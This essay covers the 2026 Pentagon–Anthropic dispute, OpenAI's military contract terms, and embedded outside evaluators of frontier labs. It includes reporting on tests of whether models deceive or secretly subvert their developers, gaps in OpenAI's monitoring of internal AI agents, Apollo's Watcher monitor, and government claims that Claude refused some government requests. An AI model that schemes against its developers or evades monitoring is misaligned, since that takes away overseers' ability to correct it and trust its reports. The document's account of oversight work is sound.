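Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic's loosened Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

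Amodei answered a day before the deadline in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. He also offered to help the department move to another provider. Anthropic said the department's new contract wording "made virtually no progress" on either limit, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). About an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to announce the government-wide ban.

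### Two laws and two rulings

In his first order, Hegseth told the Pentagon to bar its contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported. On its face, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

The formal exclusion that followed in March was narrower. It gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The government relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

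| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion | Sabotage, or otherwise manipulating a product so as to disrupt its use |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
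| Result | Permanent injunction | Exclusion from the department's systems and contracts remains |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The government's only rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum was based on the assumption that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, which the government later conceded it could not. Officials had designated Anthropic as a potential saboteur but kept negotiating with it afterwards, writing "we are very close here", and were still discussing work with it on its Mythos model. Lin struck down both the designation and the wider boycott, though she noted that the department was free to choose another vendor.

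In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court disagreed about the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. He held that training a model to decline certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even if the developer means no harm. He also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, and a dispute over whether Anthropic's limits covered an ongoing military operation overseas.

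The evidence of refusals looks weak. The incident the government repeatedly raised in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The majority's other argument is stronger. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Both points are true, but they apply to every AI developer.

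On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, military contractors still have to keep Claude out of their work for the department.

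### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI published the main clauses of its agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI nevertheless lists the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The two shared limits may still differ in substance, depending on how each company words them.

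A provision in the contract bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the department could not loosen the limit by rewriting its own policy. However, the published clauses specify a dated version only for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, not for "Department policy" in general.

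The first version of the surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law. It did not address Amodei's main example. He had written that the government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Within days, on 2 March, OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

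| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's terms from 2 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | The company's usage policy prohibits mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | The company's usage policy prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where existing rules require human control |
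| Technical enforcement | None | Models run only in the cloud, with filters that OpenAI controls and updates |
| Company's view of use | No direct view | OpenAI staff with security clearance work alongside the government |
| If the customer breaks the terms | A contract claim | OpenAI can end the contract |

OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI has a good case on enforcement, because Anthropic could neither see nor block a forbidden use. But OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker, because the government largely decides when it applies.

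The comparison also makes the designation harder to explain on security grounds. OpenAI differs from Anthropic in having accepted the clause, but it can change the filters on the military's system while it is in use, and it advertises this as a safeguard. If a vendor's ability to constrain its model is a supply chain risk, OpenAI appears to pose a greater risk than Anthropic did.

In July OpenAI published broader principles, which also cover its existing work for the department. OpenAI will not support systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human authorisation. But it does not rule out all targeting, and a human need not approve each action if people have set the type of target, the area and the time limits in advance. The principles allow more than the limit OpenAI announced in February, which was "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems".

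Less is public about the other two suppliers. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil in December 2025, and Hegseth announced in January that the military would also use xAI's Grok. Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" clause and said other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, so both companies have probably accepted the clause.

### What the refusal cost

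The contract was small for Anthropic. Spread evenly over two years, $200 million is $25 million a quarter, or about 0.2% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Amodei says Anthropic had already given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The contract's size may help explain why Anthropic held firm on military use in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause, since losing one customer mattered little compared with falling behind in the whole market.

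The designation threatened to cost Anthropic much more. In March, the company gave the appeals court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By September, Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., also abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions.

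Anthropic had a legal interest in a high estimate of its losses, and the judges who refused to suspend the exclusion in April called the financial risk "relatively contained". Anthropic's revenue that quarter was still well above OpenAI's. The company could have lost billions and still grown, because demand for its models was rising quickly.

For the same reason, revenue can't show whether people subscribed to Claude or cancelled ChatGPT in protest. OpenAI's announcement doesn't state the value of its agreement, so the company's direct gain is also unclear.

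On 13 March employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Amodei's account of the race to the top depends on the opinions of people like these. But signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the brief isn't evidence that anyone changed employer. Retired military officers, investors and technology trade associations also supported Anthropic in court. The America First Policy Institute says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that its own brief was the only one from an outside group to support the government in the appeal.

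### Who should decide what the military may do

The institute argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk for commanders even if it intends no sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote more bluntly in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The practical worry is real, because an officer planning an operation needs to know that the software will work, and Amodei was not elected to decide when it should.

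Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and says Anthropic never objected to a particular operation. He has two separate reasons for his limits, one stronger than the other.

He refuses autonomous weapons because he thinks today's models are too unreliable and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He thinks such weapons may prove critical to national defence and does not oppose them on principle. He says the department declined an offer of joint research to make them more reliable. A developer is well placed to judge reliability because it knows how its models fail. The government's lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate like hardware. If so, the department has more reason to listen to a developer's warnings.

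The surveillance limit is more political. Amodei concedes that some of what he objects to may be legal, and argues that the law has not caught up with AI. He may be right, but updating the law is normally Congress's job. Anthropic's better argument is that a company may decline to sell something.

The two sides were closer than their rhetoric suggests on whether the Pentagon could choose another contractor. Amodei said it could, and offered to make the change easy. They still disagreed about whether the government could also punish Anthropic for refusing its demands. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeal, warned that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

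OpenAI has tried to take a middle position. It says that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, but it also keeps its own list of uses it will not support. It told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. It also backs legislation on the riskiest military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

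### Whether the refusal raised the standard

The refusal handed the work to rivals, and it may also have raised the standard they work under, though only a little.

MeriTalk reported that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, and in September the department said it had stopped using the company's products. The main practical change for the military's use of AI was that limits that depend on the government's own rules replaced a flat prohibition on autonomous warfare.

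The evidence of a higher standard is OpenAI's amendment of 2 March, which addressed the problem of purchased data that Amodei had publicly described on 26 February. OpenAI says it only wanted to make its principles clear, but it was also under pressure to explain how it could accept a contract that Anthropic had called unsafe. Anthropic's public argument probably contributed to that pressure. OpenAI had also asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company, which would make its limits an industry minimum if the department agreed.

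Anthropic had some bargaining power because its models were hard to replace. The department needed about six months to switch, and officials kept talking to Anthropic even after blacklisting it. This supports Amodei's view that a company has more influence when its models are among the best. But that influence was not enough to preserve either limit once three other developers were willing to supply the department.

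The Pentagon would have found a joint refusal much harder to overcome. OpenAI says several frontier developers generally share its limits. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's wording, Hegseth could not have told Amodei that other vendors had never raised his concerns. Each company would have lost little by refusing, because no competitor would have taken the contract. Acting alone, each company had to expect that another would sign. This is the collective action problem again, except that the pressure came from a customer rather than a rival's faster release.

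The supply chain risk designation adds a penalty that competition alone would not impose. A developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms now risks losing business with military contractors as well as the contract itself. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill under discussion in Congress in July would prohibit the government from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The department could still give its business to whichever developer asked for the fewest limits.

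## Independent evaluators and the companies they assess

A developer can choose its evaluator, much as the Pentagon could choose its developer, and may be just as tempted to favour whoever asks for the least. Evaluators still matter to this dispute because several of the earlier cases depended on facts that outsiders could not check, such as whether a shorter test was a worse one. If trustworthy evaluators could check these facts, customers could reward careful companies, and a company willing to match a careful rival would not have to guess what that rival was doing.

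### What evaluators do and what they need

The simplest job for an evaluator is to set a finished model tasks shortly before its release and report what it can do. OpenAI has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups looked at whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or hack into computer systems. An evaluator can also check how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a confirmatory assessment.

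Tests of a finished model come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind July's attack on Hugging Face because the problem arose much earlier in development. To find such problems, evaluators need to see how a company trains its models and uses them internally. This requires access to partly trained versions of the model, training data, records of what AI agents did inside the company, and staff who can explain them. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with access close to an employee's, so they can follow up a suspicion without negotiating for each document.

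*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in early 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work with developers as informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements or access commitments. By early 2026, METR had much more access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before they answer.

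The developer still decides what an evaluator sees, for how long, and often what it may publish. For example, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reported that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

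OpenAI redacted non-public information from the resulting report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this concern influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

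METR takes no fee from developers, so payment can't explain any leniency toward them. But an evaluator that hopes to work with a developer again has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can share information with these employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

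The six METR evaluators at Anthropic do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it. However, the company says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, cannot see what the six are doing.

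METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, since a complaint from METR would be embarrassing.

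Other evaluators get less. Reuters described a system of three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly dispute redactions | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

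SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the review is done. That is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it means SecureBio's prospects depend on the company whose work it is judging. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement for Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to test models and check whether they behave as intended. Anthropic named Faculty its first embedded evaluator in September, before settling what Faculty would see or how it would report.

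Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot remove them.

### The fight over who controls publication

Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. In September, Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence" a few days later. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in its talks with some evaluators appeared to have shifted.

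Both companies disputed the description. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions with evaluators, because those it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

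Anthropic's reply largely confirms the story for new evaluators, and its first tier now makes the approval requirement official. OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with METR and Redwood's July and August review of its internal monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that the two groups could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, unlike in some earlier evaluations. The review was a pilot, so it may have been an exception.

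The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. Either measure could make an evaluation worse, because staff are likely to speak less freely while a colleague is watching, and evaluators confined to one company cannot compare its practices with those of others.

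Companies can reasonably worry that evaluators won't keep their information secure. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for the information METR holds, the strictest of which keeps information from most of its staff.

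Competition therefore limits outside scrutiny even at a company that wants it. A developer with no rivals would still have reason to hide information from hackers and weapon makers, but it would lose little if an evaluator learned how it trained its models.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Competition also helped to spread the idea. After Amodei promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would have them too, with "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* set out the terms:

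| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; conversations mainly with staff OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
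| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are fairly good on publication. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The terms are weaker on conversations with employees. Apollo may publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions an undocumented shortcut and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined, but not what the engineer said.

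Critics compared these arrangements with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

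Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired were harsher. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's stated reason for the firings involved inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and that the firings could make other staff more reluctant to talk to evaluators. Former employees may hold a grudge, but the published terms support their main complaint.

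Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessors checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That is probably the most serious gap. In February, OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards, and an evaluator checking compliance could have reported how OpenAI's staff understood the rule before the launch.

The episode is partly a race to the top. A rival matched Anthropic's promise within a day, much faster than anyone had copied the Responsible Scaling Policy. But the version OpenAI delivered two months later was weaker on letting outsiders choose what to examine, which is the hardest part for a company to accept. It is also unclear how much Anthropic influenced OpenAI's programme. In November OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives had signed in September, and the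 Hugging Face attack had already put the company under pressure to be more open.

### Who pays whom

METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access and tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic says an evaluator must, among other things, have no stake in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting these requirements, though free tokens have value and a developer could stop supplying them.

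OpenAI compensates its assessors with money or subsidised computing power. It says payment never depends on whether the results are favourable, according to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures. This promise rules out payment for favourable results, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. Goodfire has a more unusual relationship with OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks the collaboration looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should not treat help that a company commissions for its own researchers as an audit.

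### What access has produced

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and has been fairly critical. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from models automating AI research was low. Anthropic proposed changes, and METR published an updated review alongside the original so that readers could compare them.

On 20 October METR published its review of Anthropic's more recent claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Unpublished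 examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have reached roughly the right conclusion, but with too much confidence. The reason METR gives also matters for the future, because limited capability offers less protection as models improve.

In its next report, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this on 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. The true figure could be between 1.3 and three times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic let METR publish the report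 while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, even though the findings were awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. It said the redactions covered confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

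Both reasons are plausible, and they are hard to separate in a race because whatever helps a rival commercially also speeds up the field. Readers therefore have METR's conclusion without much of the evidence. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than METR would like. McCandlish added that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it is not yet a test of the October terms.

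METR and Redwood found gaps in the monitoring of OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has since fixed the gaps that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this.

### What older inspection markets suggest

It is too early to know whether dependence on developers will make AI evaluators lenient. Economists have looked for the same problem in older markets, where an inspector's work is easier to check.

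The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the assigned auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

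Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The trial changed several things together, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements.

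More competition between inspectors does not seem to make them stricter. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state restricted prices, so leniency was one of the few ways they could compete. This is a correlation, and places with many facilities may differ in other ways, but the loss of customers fits well with the explanation that facilities were lenient to keep business.

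Becker and Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) examines a market in which companies pay agencies to rate their bonds. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated it for decades when a third agency, Fitch, won a substantial share, gaining more in some industries than in others. Where Fitch grew most, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. The average rise was less than one step on the rating scale (A to A+ is one step). This is the weakest evidence of the three, because Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined it and found that the link disappeared once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries.

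#### How far the comparison goes

In all these markets, as in AI, the company under inspection picks its inspector and can drop one it dislikes. Inspectors can therefore lose clients by being honest, although they risk getting caught if they are lenient. In Gujarat, plants could not punish inspectors for honesty because inspectors were randomly assigned and centrally paid, and the repeat measurements made leniency riskier.

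The comparison is weaker on money. Central payment would change little for METR, which already refuses fees. But METR could lose access, and the Hugging Face report suggests that this risk is enough to influence how METR writes.

A New York motorist could switch garages without anyone noticing. If Anthropic replaced METR with an unknown firm, people would ask why, which gives METR more bargaining power than a garage. But a garage has thousands of possible customers, while METR has only a handful of frontier developers to study, so losing one would hurt METR.

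A bigger problem is that nobody has an instrument for measuring misalignment comparable to those used for pollution. Two competent auditors should get similar readings from the same chimney, and Gujarat law set a limit on those readings. METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret the data behind the November report. If a second team disagreed with the first, the first might have been too lenient, or the two might have interpreted ambiguous evidence differently.

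Developers also have more interest in an accurate result than a motorist does. A motorist who only wants a windscreen sticker gains nothing from a failed test, but a developer wants to know if its agents might attack another company. The developer therefore has reason to want a frank report for itself and a milder one for everyone else, which is consistent with the long private report and short public summary from OpenAI's monitoring review. This makes an evaluator's right to publish more important in AI than the fee.

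### Proposed remedies

Some reformers want to change who demands audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits and develop standards for them. AVERI does not plan to conduct audits itself. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years.

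A paper published with the launch proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, outsiders run some tests with limited access, much as they did when the paper came out. The highest level would be reliable enough for governments to base a treaty on.

Brundage thinks demand for audits could come from large business customers, from insurers, or from investors who fear a lawsuit if a model causes a disaster. All three can require an audit before they buy, insure or invest. Insurers seem the most promising because they lose money if an auditor is too lenient. One specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to AVERI. But insurers have a financial interest only in the losses they have agreed to cover, and none could pay for a global catastrophe. Credit ratings are also a warning, because investors relied on them even though the companies issuing the bonds chose and paid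 the agencies. AVERI's plan would work better if the insurer or investor also chose the auditor.

Apollo has concentrated on how to do the work. Its principles for embedded evaluation, published on 30 September, centre on specific claims and public reports. The developer states what it believes about its models, and the evaluator tests each statement and publishes the result. At OpenAI, Apollo is assessing four claims:

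1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
2. Strong tests do not draw out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Working through a list makes it much easier for readers to see what an evaluator checked and what it could not establish, but the evaluator may never look at a problem that is not on the list. METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment would cover a wider range of problems but require more access, which may be why OpenAI agreed to only part of it.

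Evaluators have also tried to agree on minimum terms, so that a developer cannot pick whoever demands the least. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter that calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI's November agreements suggest that credible evaluators do not yet all hold to such terms, since the four assessors accepted quite different conditions.

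The Gujarat trial points to a more thorough reform, in which developers would pay into a common fund and an outside body would assign the evaluators. Paying centrally would be fairly easy. Repeat checks also look feasible, because a second team could read a random sample of the same transcripts. Random assignment would be harder because few people are qualified, and Kahn notes that the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers. Moving evaluators between rivals would also increase developers' fear of leaks, which already makes them restrict access. A developer taking part voluntarily could also refuse an evaluator it had not chosen, so the outside body would probably need legal powers.

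Even a fully independent team might be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag after Anthropic's announcement. He argued that employee-level access brings an employee's volume of documents, and that six people who also have to design their own tests will spend most of their time keeping up. He said large banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of established procedure. In his experience, two security auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach and leave the rest unexamined.

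John Strand, who owns another security company, called the same announcement the best news he had seen all week and said that companies rarely volunteer for this much scrutiny. His view is compatible with Krell's. Krell is right that six people cannot certify a whole company, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that AI agents are not yet reliable enough to make up for the shortage of people. But six people with unrestricted access can check particular claims, and a developer that does not know which records they will check next has some reason to keep all of them in order. Krell would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

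## Apollo Research and the business of selling safety tools

Apollo Research, one of the four assessors now working inside OpenAI, also sells safety software to companies that use OpenAI's coding agents. Vendors like Apollo offer another way for competition to support safety. Even if developers don't compete on safety themselves, other companies might sell safety tools.

### From nonprofit to company

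Apollo started in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers, under a fiscal sponsor (a charity that handles money and legal duties for smaller groups). It relied on donors, including Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $2,178,700. Apollo became known for testing whether models scheme, or secretly pursue their own goals while appearing to obey.

On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Apollo Research (2026) said that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its evaluations. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

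The investment firm 50Y led the seed round, joined by Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and several others. Apollo said that investors had offered more than it accepted, but it did not say how much it raised. It set up a product team separate from its researchers. Donors still pay for part of its governance work and some of its research.

Donors had also paid for the research that the new company wanted to use. Giving the company this intellectual property for free would have handed a charitable asset to shareholders. Apollo hired an outside firm to value it, and the company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. This was the right procedure, but Apollo's announcement doesn't include the price, so outsiders can't judge whether it was fair. The nonprofit's remaining money will go toward its original mission.

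#### What the mission seats can prevent

Apollo's board had three seats at the time of the conversion. The company reserved the third seat, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for "mission directors" who are independent of Apollo and its funders. These directors may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used in his race model.

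A mission director can vote against a profitable plan without having to defend the vote in terms of profit. The director would also probably hear about a plan to abandon safety research before outsiders did, and could cast the deciding vote if the other two directors disagreed.

But mission directors are always a minority. If each director has one vote, they hold one vote in three now and would hold two in six later, or one in five if the board had five directors. They could not stop a united majority from selling the company or moving its researchers to the product team. Apollo's announcement mentions no veto and does not explain who can remove a mission director, though the company said it was still working on further safeguards.

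PBC status adds only a little protection. In a discussion of the conversion, one commenter warned that it might deter investors, but a founder of another safety startup, Fulcrum Research, replied that no investor had seemed to care at the seed stage. If investors don't mind the status, it may be because they don't expect it to cost them money.

### What Apollo has sold and published since

Apollo's product is Watcher, which monitors coding agents (AI programs that write and run software with little supervision). Apollo introduced it in February with the networking company Tailscale. Watcher scores each action before the agent takes it. It lets the agent read files or run ordinary tests, but blocks it from leaking a password or publishing private code, and gives the user an explanation. Watcher also searches records of past sessions for failures.

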